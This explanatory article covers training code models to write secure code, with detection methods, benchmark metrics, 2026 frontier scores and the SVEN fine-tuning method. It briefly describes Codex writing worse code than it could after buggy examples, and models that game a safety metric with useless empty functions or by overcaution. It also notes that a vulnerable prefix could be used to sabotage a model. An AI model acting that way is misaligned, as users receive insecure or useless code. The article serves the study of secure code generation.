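# Training code models to write secure code with demonstrations and reinforcement learning

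## The problem and the 2021 proposal

A code model is a language model that writes or edits computer programs. Some code models complete a line or a function while a programmer types, and others work alone as agents, reading and changing files across a whole project. Code models often write programs that run correctly but contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make the program do something its owner forbids. Security training aims to change the model itself so that it writes such flaws less often. The two main methods are giving the model examples of good code to imitate, and scoring the model's own attempts and making the better ones more probable.

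The security of code written by models became a practical question in June 2021, when the code-hosting company GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside the programmer's editor. Copilot ran on a descendant of Codex, a family of OpenAI models. Users and researchers soon asked how secure its suggestions were, and in an online discussion of Copilot that year, one participant outlined a way to make them more secure.

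### Why a model trained on public code reproduces its flaws

A language model learns to predict text. Its developers give it a passage, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjust the model to make the actual fragment more probable. After billions of these steps, the model can continue a program much as the programmers who wrote the code in its training data would have.

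Codex learned from the code of roughly everyone who had put Python on GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories. The researchers cut this to 159 gigabytes by removing files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained too few letters and digits, but they did not filter for vulnerabilities.

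The training objective affects security because such a model generates the most likely completion, which need not be the best one by any measure a programmer cares about (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*). If half of the public code for a task is unsafe, roughly half of the model's attempts will be too. Some public code is also outdated. Programmers once considered MD5 good enough for hashing stored passwords, and later a single round of a stronger algorithm. Current practice calls for many rounds or a dedicated library, but the old code is still on GitHub. When Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot three tasks that involved storing passwords, 40 of its 61 programs protected them badly, often with MD5.

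### A function that works and is open to attack

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that looks up a user by name in a database. Programs address most databases in SQL, a language for queries, so the function has to build an SQL query that contains the name. One way is to paste the name into the text of the query:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
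    return cur.fetchall()
```

If the name is Alice, the database receives a request for all users whose name is 'Alice'. But the name may come from a form on a public website, where a visitor can type anything. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor might type `' OR '1'='1`. The first apostrophe closes the quotation, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command. The database then looks for every row in which the name is empty or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns the whole table.

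The safe version uses a parameterised query, in which a placeholder marks the spot where the name belongs:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Here the function passes the name to the database library as a separate value, and the library treats it as data no matter what characters it contains. Given the same malicious input, the database looks for a user whose name is that entire string and finds none.

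An ordinary functional test puts Alice and Bob into the table, looks up Alice and checks that her row comes back. Both versions pass, though a tester who happened to try O'Brien would see the first one crash because the apostrophe breaks the query. This matters for training because functional tests were the usual measure of code models. Chen and colleagues, for example, tested Codex on 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 such tests each. A developer choosing between two models by such a score has no reason to prefer the one that writes parameterised queries.

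### Types of flaw and how much harm they do

Security researchers sort flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each type a number. The MITRE Corporation, which maintains the catalogue, describes it in its *CWE-89* as a community-developed list of weaknesses that can become vulnerabilities. SQL injection is number 89, and it is common. A public vulnerability database, cited here as GCVE's *CWE-89*, links more than 28,000 recorded vulnerabilities to it.

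The types form a tree, from very abstract to very specific, and one piece of code can fall under several of them. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a shopping-list program in C that reads the number of items from the user and reserves memory for that many without checking the number. A user who enters a huge number can exhaust the machine's memory, and a negative number wraps around into a huge positive one. The flaw can be classed as poor input validation, excessive memory allocation, uncontrolled resource use or integer overflow, each with its own number.

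A CWE number identifies the kind of mistake, not its severity. Severity is the harm that follows if someone exploits the mistake, and it depends a good deal on where the code runs. The pasted query does little damage in a script that only its author uses, but behind a hospital's login page it can expose every patient's records. A severe failure is generated code with a vulnerability that would let an attacker do serious harm, such as stealing a database or taking control of a server.

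### What the first tests found

Chen and colleagues included a small security test in their paper. They asked Codex models of several sizes for code that sets up encryption, and counted an answer as clearly insecure if it used RSA encryption with a key that was too short (under 2,048 bits) or AES encryption in ECB mode, which cryptographers advise against. The models often made such choices across about 30,000 samples. Larger models did not do reliably better, although the largest had more than ten times the parameters of the smallest. The test covered only two settings, so it is weak evidence about security in general, but it gave a first reason to doubt that larger models alone would solve the problem.

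A second experiment in the same paper tested ordinary bugs and provides more evidence about the mechanism. The researchers placed three solved problems before each new task, with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even when the prompt told it to write correct code, and the gap widened as the models grew. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, meaning that a model is capable of what the user wants but does something else. They thought it unlikely that the prompts' unfamiliarity explained much of the effect, because Codex had been trained on GitHub code, much of it poor.

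They also asked for a larger study of common vulnerabilities, which Pearce and colleagues supplied in August 2021. They wrote 89 incomplete programs, each with a gap where naive but working code could contain a particular type of flaw, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. This gave 1,689 usable programs. The researchers checked them with CodeQL, a static analyser (a program that looks for vulnerabilities in source code without running it), and by hand where CodeQL could not. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable.

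The rate varied widely by type. Going by the study's counts for individual tasks, 55 of 66 programs let an attacker pass commands to the operating system, and 33 of 57 allowed SQL injection. Only 12 of 63 allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people will open.

The 40% is the rate on tasks that the researchers chose because they make mistakes likely, not the share of all Copilot code that was vulnerable. Their marking, however, was lenient. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely was, and checked each program only for the one flaw that its task was chosen to test. They did not check whether the programs worked, so a function that updated a record when the task was to delete it could still count as safe. They also did not weigh severity, so the study does not give a rate of severe failures. A login page that reveals whether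 the username or the password was wrong counted the same as one that lets an attacker take over the server.

The results most directly relevant to training come from 17 variations on a single database task, writing a function that removes an email address from all subscriptions. As in the user lookup, the code could either paste the value into the query or use a placeholder. With the basic prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions were open to SQL injection. When the researchers added another database function to the same file, none of 18 suggestions was vulnerable if that function was safe, but 17 of 18 were if it was unsafe. Asking for security did not help. A request to do the task "in a secure manner" led to 10 vulnerable suggestions out of 25, and a comment claiming that someone had fixed an SQL injection vulnerability led to 12.

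Pearce and colleagues warned that these small samples may not support statistical conclusions. Still, the change from 0 to 17 is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits the experiment with buggy examples. Copilot could already write the parameterised query, but whether it did depended on the kind of code around the gap, and an example influenced it much more than a polite request did.

### The proposal

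The discussion of Copilot had started from a similar worry. One participant found two flaws in a sample function on the product's web page, which Copilot had written to send a piece of text to an online service and check whether its tone was positive. The function used an unencrypted connection, and it pasted the text straight into the request, so a crafted text could fill in other fields. The second flaw resembles the pasted name in `find_user`. Others replied that the service's own documentation gave the unencrypted address and that ordinary JavaScript programmers make both mistakes all the time. A participant who had worked on the models behind Copilot expected no significant effect on computer security, because a model of average code would write average code and leave the world's share of vulnerable lines about the same.

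Another participant, writing as an outside alignment researcher (someone who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend), suggested that developers fine-tune the model for quality, with particular attention to security, first on better demonstrations and eventually with reinforcement learning. The participant said they could not speak to the details of Copilot or Codex and did not know much about computer security. The proposal is a few sentences long and contains no experiment.

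A demonstration is a task with a good answer. In supervised fine-tuning, developers further train a model that has already learned from public code on chosen demonstrations, which raises the probability of the demonstrated answers. For the user lookup, a demonstration would pair the programmer's request with the parameterised version. Developers hope that after enough varied examples the model will also use placeholders in database functions that no demonstration covered.

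In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each one, and training makes the attempts with better scores more probable. Nobody has to write a good answer, as long as the person or program can recognise one. The author gave no reason for putting demonstrations first. One practical reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears among the attempts, and a model that almost always pastes the name into the query rarely produces a secure attempt to strengthen.

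The author gave two reasons for thinking security an interesting case for alignment research. The first was that "narrowly superhuman" performance, which means doing better than some group of people at one particular task though not in general, seemed a reasonable aim even with the models of 2021. The author did not say which group, and beating the average programmer at avoiding SQL injection is much easier than beating a specialist who reviews code for a living. There was a decent argument for the weaker aim of beating the average programmer. Programmers forget the placeholder because they are tired or were never taught about it, and a model that has acquired the habit will not tire. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a company can generate millions of completions and train a model away from the common mistakes, while teaching the same lesson to millions of engineers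 is very hard. Chen and colleagues were more guarded, saying that training might one day make a model's code safer than a typical programmer's but that this was "far from certain". Whether it makes sense to aim for beating specialists, and who could then check the model's work, are harder questions that need separate treatment.

The author's second reason was that people in security care a great deal about rare failures, so developers could aim for error rates close to zero for many kinds of severe failure. As a made-up example, if programmers accepted a million database functions from a code model in a year and 40% were open to injection, there would be 400,000 vulnerabilities. Cutting the rate to 1% would be a great success by the usual standards of machine learning, but it would still leave 10,000, and an attacker needs only one in the right place. The argument about average code does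 not account for this, because the average can hold steady or even improve while a few bad cases cause the harm.

The target was sensibly limited to "many kinds" of severe failure rather than all of them. SQL injection has a known remedy that works nearly everywhere, so a rate near zero is conceivable. A missing permission check is harder to eliminate, because whether a user should see a given record depends on what the program's owner wants, and the code may give no indication of that. Pearce and colleagues left missing authorisation out of their study partly for this reason, treating it as a fault in a program's design rather than in any particular line.

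Chen and colleagues had proposed much the same plan in an appendix to their paper. They suggested removing buggy and insecure code from the training data, fine-tuning on high-quality code, and then using reinforcement learning from human judgements of whether the generated code was correct and helpful. They noted that most people find it very hard to write code without bugs, so a company cannot simply hire programmers to write flawless demonstrations and may have to filter existing code with analysis tools instead. The people who score the model's code also have trouble with bugs, and Chen and colleagues thought they would need help from automated tests and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification.

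Another problem with human review is that people tend to over-rely on automated tools, as Raterink (2021) pointed out in *Assessing the safety risks of software written by artificial intelligence*, within weeks of Copilot's release. He noted that an early user had already found suggestions open to SQL injection. A programmer who trusts the assistant may accept such a suggestion without checking it, which is a reason to fix the model and not depend on review alone.

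Later research supports some of this caution. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a research review, reports that newer versions of Copilot had improved but still generated insecure code. In *secure and useful models are reasonable* (2025), a team in Amazon's 2025 Nova AI Challenge found it hard to get secure outputs with the standard recipe of supervised fine-tuning followed by training on preferences between answers. Both steps of the 2021 proposal require a way to reliably tell the two versions of `find_user` apart many thousands of times, which developers' existing functional tests could not do.

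## How insecure code is detected and counted

To say that a model writes vulnerable code 40% of the time, researchers have to decide whether each program is vulnerable. They run a static analyser over the source code, ask another language model to review it, or run the program and attack it. All three methods should catch the version of `find_user` that pastes a name into an SQL query, but they often disagree on code that differs only slightly from it. When developers use the verdicts as rewards, the mistakes carry over into training.

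### Three ways to judge `find_user`

A static analyser marks values that could come from outside the program and follows them from statement to statement. The unsafe `find_user` takes `name` as an argument, puts it into a string and passes that string to `cur.execute`. The analyser has `cur.execute` on its list of dangerous destinations, so it reports an SQL injection. The safe version passes `name` separately from the command, so the analyser reports nothing. The check takes little compute and doesn't need a database.

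If a programmer still pastes the name into the query but first rejects any name containing something other than letters, the function is safe from injection, because an attacker needs an apostrophe to break out of the quotation. Many analysers would still report it because they do not work out which inputs pass the check. Veracode, which sells a static analyser, describes its engine in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) as neither flow-sensitive nor path-sensitive, which roughly means that it does not track the order in which statements run or which branch the program took. Veracode calls the trade-off between false alarms and misses fundamental to static analysis. An analyser misses a flaw when it cannot follow the data's route or when no rule describes the flaw. For example, if any visitor to a site can call `find_user` and read a stranger's record, the flaw is a missing permission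 check, which an analyser cannot find by looking for data that reaches a dangerous destination.

A language model acting as a judge is asked to look for vulnerabilities in the code. It can account for the letters-only check, and it may report that nothing stops a stranger from looking up Alice. It may also flag the safe version because `SELECT *` returns every column, perhaps including a password hash. Whether that is a false alarm depends on what the table holds, which the judge may be unable to check.

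Model judges also miss a lot in larger programs. *Security Benchmark*, from the AI training-data company Appen, tested 21 models on 41 security exercises containing 141 vulnerabilities that human experts had verified. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.4% of them. Appen says individual experts miss flaws too, especially when data enters in one file and causes harm several files away. *DeepsecBench*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, scores models on a combination of the share of real flaws they find and the share of their reports that are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 35.58. Neither company tested short functions, which are easier to judge, so these figures are a poor guide to how a model would judge `find_user`.

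The remaining method is to attack the program. A security test for `find_user` might look like this:

```python
def test_injection(db):
    add_users(db, ["Alice", "Bob"])
    rows = find_user(db, "' OR '1'='1")
    assert len(rows) == 0
```

The pasted version returns both rows and fails, while the parameterised version returns none and passes. A successful attack shows that the code is insecure, and anyone can repeat it with the same input. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the code is secure, because a function that returns nothing for names containing the word OR would pass this test, although an attacker could still use the command UNION to attach a second query. Safe code can also fail the test. If the letters-only function raises an error for a bad name instead of returning an empty list, the test stops with that error, and a careless marking scheme records the function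 as insecure.

In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes occur in practice. They collected 2,450 working solutions that coding agents had written for tasks based on real vulnerability fixes, and checked them with the security tests that came with those fixes. These human-written tests rejected 98.3% of the vulnerable solutions, but also 16.7% of the secure ones. Most of the false alarms came from tests that required a detail of the original fix. For example, if the original fix redirected unauthorised visitors to a login page, its test might reject a solution that refused the request instead. When the tests missed a vulnerability, it was usually because they tried only one input or one route through the code.

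The 98.3% figure is probably somewhat too high. The researchers also checked every solution with a second set of tests, written by an AI system, and assumed the verdict was correct wherever the two sets agreed. They ran separate attacks only on the 179 solutions where the sets disagreed, so if both sets missed a vulnerability, the code was counted as secure.

### The joint pass rate and the security share

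None of these methods can find an injection in the following function:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    return []
```

It is perfectly safe and completely useless, which is why a count of vulnerabilities means little without a count of working programs.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at various tasks. Sixty pass their functional tests, and 30 of those 60 also pass their security tests. Two rates describe the result:

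joint pass rate = functional and secure attempts ÷ all attempts = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%

security share = functional and secure attempts ÷ functional attempts = 30 ÷ 60 = 50%

The joint pass rate, which papers call SecPass, FuncSec or func-sec@1, is the chance that one attempt produces code that both works and is safe. The security share, which some papers call SecRatio, is the chance that a program is safe given that it works. This matters to a user who accepts code after seeing it run.

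A "safety rate" used alone counts every attempt in which the check finds no vulnerability. Suppose 35 of the 40 broken attempts in the example crash before they reach the database or return nothing. The safety rate is then (30 + 35) ÷ 100, or 65%, more than double the joint pass rate. A model could raise the safety rate to 100% by answering every request with the empty function above.

The security share has a milder form of this weakness. If training made the model so cautious that only 20 attempts worked and 15 of those were secure, the share would rise from 50% to 75% while the joint pass rate fell from 30% to 15%. The joint pass rate can also mislead, because it can rise even when the model produces more vulnerable programs. If a more capable model solved 90 tasks, 36 of them securely, its joint pass rate would be 36%, but users would receive 54 working programs with a vulnerability instead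 of 30.

The joint pass rate equals the functional pass rate multiplied by the security share, so it can rise entirely because the model programs better, with no change in how often working code is secure. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also reports a "security gap", the functional pass rate minus the joint pass rate. In the example, the gap is 30 points for the original model and only 5 for the overcautious one, so a model can also score better on this measure by solving fewer tasks.

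### Benchmarks that run the code

Older tests of code models mostly relied on static checks, as Pearce and colleagues did with CodeQL. The insecure-code tests in CyberSecEval, Meta's 2023 suite, also match a model's output against static rules and do not establish that the code works. Several later benchmarks run both functional and security tests, so they can report how often a model's code passes both.

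CWEval (Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses small programming problems in several languages, with tests for both function and security. Its vulnerability types include injection flaws like the one in `find_user` and memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint pass rate of 48.2% on CWEval for QwQ 32B, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its parameters), before any security training. All the models trained in *SecPI* were open-weight, so their CWEval results do not show how the most capable models of 2026 perform.

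*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger task, writing the whole backend of a web application, which runs on the server and handles users' data. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks in six languages, for a total of 392 tasks. For each task, the model receives a written description and a specification of the requests the application must answer. The researchers start the finished application, check that it works, and then run attacks that security experts designed for the scenario. Some attacks send malicious requests, such as an SQL injection. Others inspect what the application leaves behind, such as unencrypted passwords in its database. The tests depend only on the application's behaviour, so the same attack can be run against a backend in any of the 14 frameworks.

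When BaxBench appeared, only 38% of the best model's solutions were both correct and secure. On average across the models, about half of the working programs were successfully attacked. Task size makes a large difference to the score. QwQ 32B scored 48.2% on CWEval but only about 18% on BaxBench, even after Wang, Mündler and colleagues had trained it on BaxBench's format.

SusVibes is closer to the work coding agents do, which is adding features to existing software. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from historical fixes in open-source Python projects, where a programmer had implemented a feature with a vulnerability that someone later repaired. For each fix, they went back to the version before the repair, removed the feature, and wrote a request for it that does not mention the vulnerability. The agent must reimplement the feature inside the project. Functional tests check that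 it works, and hidden security tests, taken from the historical repair, check for the original vulnerability.

The first version of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) had 200 tasks. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4 working through SWE-Agent, a program that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. Of its solutions, 61% worked, and 10.5% both worked and were secure. The current benchmark has 186 tasks, and the 2026 version of the paper reports 57% and 11.8% for the same model and agent, so about 21% of the working solutions were secure. As with Copilot in 2021, warning the model about security risks helped little. Zhao and colleagues found that even when the request named the relevant CWE type, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose by only about 3 points, while the share that worked fell by as much as 7.

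The way tasks are selected complicates any comparison between models and people. SusVibes includes only tasks that human programmers failed, so a model with a joint pass rate of 20% has done better than those programmers on a fifth of the tasks, but it is not necessarily better than them at ordinary work. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues reconstruct the situations in which developers introduced 105 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, to make the comparison between people and agents fairer. But these tasks were also chosen because people had failed them, and a fair comparison would need new programmers to attempt the same tasks.

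### Frontier scores in 2026

The most complete record of SusVibes scores comes from Endor Labs, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells security tools for coding agents. It first repeated some of the original experiments. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports pass rates of 55% functional and 7.5% joint for SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 61% and 10.5% in the original paper. Endor Labs has since tested new models as they came out. The table shows scores for Anthropic's models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scores for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), and the older ones come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The last column is the joint pass rate divided by the functional pass rate.

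| Model in Claude Code | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Security share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

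From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the functional pass rate rose by 33 points and the joint pass rate by less than 5. The security share hardly changed, so the newer models solved more tasks but left about the same fraction of their working solutions open to attack. From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1, by contrast, the joint pass rate rose by 27 points and the functional pass rate by 9. The security share of OpenAI's models also rose. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, Compagna (2026) reports pass rates of 67.6% functional and 20.1% joint for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 82.1% and 34.1% for its successor Astra, both run through OpenAI's coding agent Codex. This is an increase in security share from 30% to 42%.

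In April 2026, Compagna could fairly say that agents were getting better at writing working code but not at writing safe code. Agents have since improved at writing safe code too, but the security of their code is still poor. More than half of the working solutions from Fable 5.1 and Astra failed the security tests.

University researchers have confirmed the earlier part of this trend but not yet the recent jump. In *AuraForge*, Wang and colleagues found that 84.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions worked and 21.5% were both working and secure. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, the figures were 79.6% and 15.6%. This means that 25% and 20% of the two models' working solutions were secure, close to the 21% in the SusVibes paper. On a new set of 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, 92.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions worked, but only 18.3% were also secure. The high scores for Opus 5, Astra and Fable 5.1 come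 only from Endor Labs' measurements.

Those measurements are uncertain by more than a few points, for several reasons. The surrounding agent has a large effect. When Endor Labs moved Fable 5 from Claude Code to the Cursor editor, the joint pass rate rose from under 20% to 29%. Each agent attempts each task only once, so Fable 5.1's 3-point lead over Astra amounts to about six tasks. Endor Labs has also revised its scores for old runs. Between April and June, it changed the joint figure for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code from 8.4% to 10.6%.

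Memorisation causes the largest corrections. The SusVibes fixes are public, so a model may have seen the answer in training, or may find it in the project's stored history. Endor Labs uses automatic signals to flag suspicious solutions, has a language model decide which ones were copied, and gives no credit for those. This lowered Opus 5's score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, and left Astra's unchanged. The table shows the lower figures. They may be too low, since a model that remembered an answer might have been able to work it out anyway, and they depend on a model judge with the weaknesses described above.

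Overly strict tests can have little effect on a model's overall score. In the AuraForge comparison, human-written tests for Python rejected 96.2% of vulnerable solutions and 12.8% of secure ones. If the same error rates hold for GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes, its measured security share of 25.5% corresponds to a true share of about 26%, because the vulnerable solutions wrongly accepted nearly offset the secure ones wrongly rejected. Individual tasks can still be unfair. Across all three languages, the human-written tests for 33 of 183 tasks rejected every secure solution that any agent produced. For this reason, Endor Labs excludes SusVibes tasks with overly strict tests from its scores.

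Results for frontier models on BaxBench are more limited. *SecureVibe* (Wang et al.) found that GPT-5.6 Sol passed the functional tests on 57.9% of its tasks, so its joint pass rate could be no higher than that. OpenAI's much older o1 reached 62% in the original BaxBench study, but the two studies ran their models differently, so the lower number does not mean that models have got worse.

### Why security lagged behind

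Compagna attributes the slow start to security mistakes being harder to notice than functional ones. Developers learn that a function is broken from a failed test or a user's bug report, but a function with an SQL injection vulnerability causes no visible problem until someone attacks it. Models trained on the results of functional tests therefore get a lot of feedback on whether code works and very little on whether it is secure. This explanation is plausible and fits a security share that stayed flat while functional scores rose, but none of these studies tested it by varying the feedback.

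In the SecureVibe study, Wang, Peng and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the weaker Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks that both had solved functionally. The weaker model was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security requirement or to test for it, and tended to stop once the functional tests passed. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, passing the security test had a correlation of 0.47 with writing a protection against the relevant flaw, 0.29 with planning for the security requirement, and 0.20 with testing for it. These correlations are modest, and the first is expected almost by definition, since code that contains the right protection should pass. Still, they suggest that many failures begin with the model never considering the danger.

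It is less clear why the share rose in the summer of 2026, because the scores fit two explanations. Developers may have started to train models for security, or models that check their own work more thoroughly may find vulnerabilities along with other bugs.

Veracode finds no such rise. Over four rounds of tests covering more than 100 models, the average model chose secure code in 55% of cases in the first report and 56% in the summer of 2026. GPT-5.5 led the latest round with 68%, below the 72% GPT-5 Mini had reached the year before. Veracode sells both the analyser that marks the answers and protection against insecure code, which is reason enough to treat the flat result with some caution.

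Veracode's method also explains part of the difference from SusVibes. Each of its 80 tasks gives a model one function with a missing piece and a comment describing that piece. There are five tasks for each combination of four languages and four vulnerability types. Veracode checks that the result compiles but does not run functional tests, so its pass rate resembles the bare safety rate. It tests models without an agent and does not mention security in the request, while Endor Labs asks its agents to follow security best practices. A model could therefore get better at finding risks in a large project without improving much on Veracode's tasks.

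Results varied widely by type of vulnerability. Models chose the secure option in 83% of the SQL injection tasks and 87% of those about encryption, but in only 15% of those about cross-site scripting and 12% of those about log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's records. Veracode argues that a parameterised query is the right choice wherever the value comes from, so a model can learn to use one by habit. Whether a value needs cleaning before it goes into a web page or a log depends on its source, which a model that sees only one function cannot determine. This is a convincing explanation of the results on these tasks. Veracode also calls the problem an architectural limitation that more training data will not solve, but its tasks cannot establish this because they withhold information that a model needs and that an agent with access to the whole project can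 look up.

### Flaws that the scores do not count

One SusVibes task involves Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, whose original version let anyone on the network read its error log. Another involves Vyper, a programming language whose compiler had a bug that let programs write outside the memory reserved for a list. Each counts as one task, regardless of what an attacker could do with the flaw. None of the joint pass rates in this section weight vulnerabilities by severity, so two models with the same score may differ greatly in how often their code lets an attacker take over a server. A benchmark could use the severity scores that public databases assign to many known vulnerabilities as weights, although the harm also depends on where the code runs.

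The benchmark covers some flaws that involve several parts of a program. In the Home Assistant task, Fable 5.1 had to read how another file served static files to find that this route skipped the password check. According to Compagna, it was the only model in the comparison to solve that task securely. But the benchmark asks for one feature at a time and tests for one known flaw, so it doesn't cover vulnerabilities that arise when an agent adds two harmless-looking features months apart. BaxBench doesn't cover them either, because it starts every application from scratch.

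Each benchmark also finds only the types of flaw for which someone has written a test. BaxBench covers 13 CWE types. Published counts for SusVibes range from 76 to 79, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues found 177 when they collected fixes in three languages. Veracode left out unsafe file paths because a model has no way to determine which paths are legitimate in a given application. Even for a covered type, the test usually checks one place in the code. If an agent avoids the historical flaw in a SusVibes task but introduces a different one two lines later, the solution still counts as secure. A perfect joint pass rate would therefore mean that the code had survived a few hundred specific attacks, which is far too few to support a claim that severe failures almost never happen.

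## Training on demonstrations and on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code

The most direct way to get a model to write the parameterised `find_user` is to train it on functions that use parameterised queries. This is supervised fine-tuning, the first step of the 2021 proposal. Researchers soon found that secure examples were hard to collect and that a model can closely imitate a secure program without learning much about what makes it secure.

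### What a model learns from one demonstration

Fine-tuning uses the same next-fragment prediction as the original training, but on demonstrations, such as a request for the user lookup answered by the safe `find_user`. The training software splits the answer into tokens, the usual name for these fragments. Given the instruction and the correct answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, which training lowers step by step, adds up how badly the model predicted the actual ones:

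```text
L_SFT = − Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t)
```

Here x is the instruction, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is all the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6.

The two versions of `find_user` are identical until just after `WHERE name = `, where the safe version continues with `%s` and the vulnerable one closes the string and inserts the name directly. If the safe function has 40 tokens and the model gives `%s` a probability of 0.4, that token adds 0.92 to the loss. The other three tokens of placeholder code are easy to predict after `%s`, so at a probability of 0.95 each they add only 0.15 in total. The remaining 36 tokens have nothing to do with security and reflect choices such as what to call the cursor and whether to fetch all the rows at once. If the model gives each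 of them a probability of 0.8, they add 8.0, which is 88% of the total loss. Most of the training signal from this demonstration therefore teaches the model one programmer's habits.

These probabilities are invented, but the proportion is realistic. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024), the code that differed between the vulnerable and repaired versions made up about 9% of the tokens in the training programs. Longer functions can make the imbalance worse. In an earlier dataset from *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023), functions with SQL injection flaws averaged 18 lines, while those that wrote outside their reserved memory averaged 199.

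### Where secure examples come from

Public software projects record every change to their code as a commit. A commit that fixes a vulnerability provides two versions of the same function, one vulnerable and one repaired.

Such commits are hard to find. He and Vechev read through three existing collections of supposed security fixes by hand. Commits in one collection had been selected by keyword, so it included a change whose message contained "path" and "fix" but which only renamed a directory. Other commits repaired a real flaw but also tidied up unrelated code, or used a function that exists in only one project. After discarding these, they had 803 pairs covering nine types of vulnerability, with SQL injection the most common. They also trained on all 15,207 pairs from the same collections, but security and functional correctness were both worse, even though this dataset was 19 times larger.

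He and colleagues automated the search. From 145 million GitHub commits, they kept about 150,000 whose messages contained suitable keywords and which changed at most 40 lines in two files. They then ran CodeQL on the project before and after each change. It could analyse only about 25,000 of them, mostly because the researchers could not resolve the others' dependencies. In 1,211 cases, CodeQL reported a vulnerability before the change and none of that type afterwards. Two types dominated, so the researchers rebalanced the set. They also cleaned it, which left 465 examples. GPT-4 wrote an instruction for each, describing what both versions do without mentioning security.

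This yield is tiny, and the dataset includes only repairs of flaws that CodeQL can detect, which limits what a model can learn from it. For example, a commit that adds a missing permission check will usually be absent. In *PROSEC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) point out that repairs are also scarce because programmers correct many insecure drafts before they commit anything, so those mistakes and their repairs never appear in public.

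Later projects therefore had language models write much of the training data. One example is HexaCoder, a 2024 method by Hajipour and colleagues. *SecPI*, by Wang and colleagues, groups it with methods that synthesise examples but still need experts to supply information about the vulnerabilities. ProSec, by Xu and colleagues, has the model repair its own flawed programs, and SecPI has a stronger model reason about security while it solves ordinary coding tasks.

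### SVEN and SafeCoder

Researchers first dealt with the imbalance between tokens by training mainly on the code that the repair changed. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than those of 2026, but their loss functions show clearly what a model can learn from a pair of programs.

SVEN, a method by He and Vechev, trains two prefixes without changing the model's own parameters. A prefix is a short sequence of numerical vectors that the model processes as if it were earlier context. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code. Each is about 0.1% of the model's size.

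For every training program, SVEN builds a mask m, which is 1 for tokens in the changed code and 0 elsewhere. Its loss has three parts:

```text
L_LM = − Σ m_t · log P(y_t | y_<t, c)

L_CT = − Σ m_t · log [ P(y_t | y_<t, c) / (P(y_t | y_<t, c) + P(y_t | y_<t, c′)) ]

L_KL = Σ (1 − m_t) · KL( P(· | y_<t, c) ‖ P(· | y_<t) )

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL
```

Here c is the prefix that matches the program, c′ is the opposite prefix, and the two w's are weights. In the safe `find_user`, L_LM makes `%s` more probable under the secure prefix. L_CT compares the probability of `%s` under the two prefixes. At that token, it is 0.69 if the probabilities are equal, and falls to 0.36 if they are 0.7 under the secure prefix and 0.3 under the vulnerable one. L_KL applies to the unchanged code, such as `cur = db.cursor()`, and penalises differences between the model's predictions with and without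 a prefix.

He and Vechev used CodeQL to check the programs that models wrote for 18 small tasks. For CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%. The vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%, so the same data could help someone distribute a sabotaged model. The secure prefix also reduced the share of ordinary programming problems that the model solved on the first attempt, from 14.0% to 11.7%.

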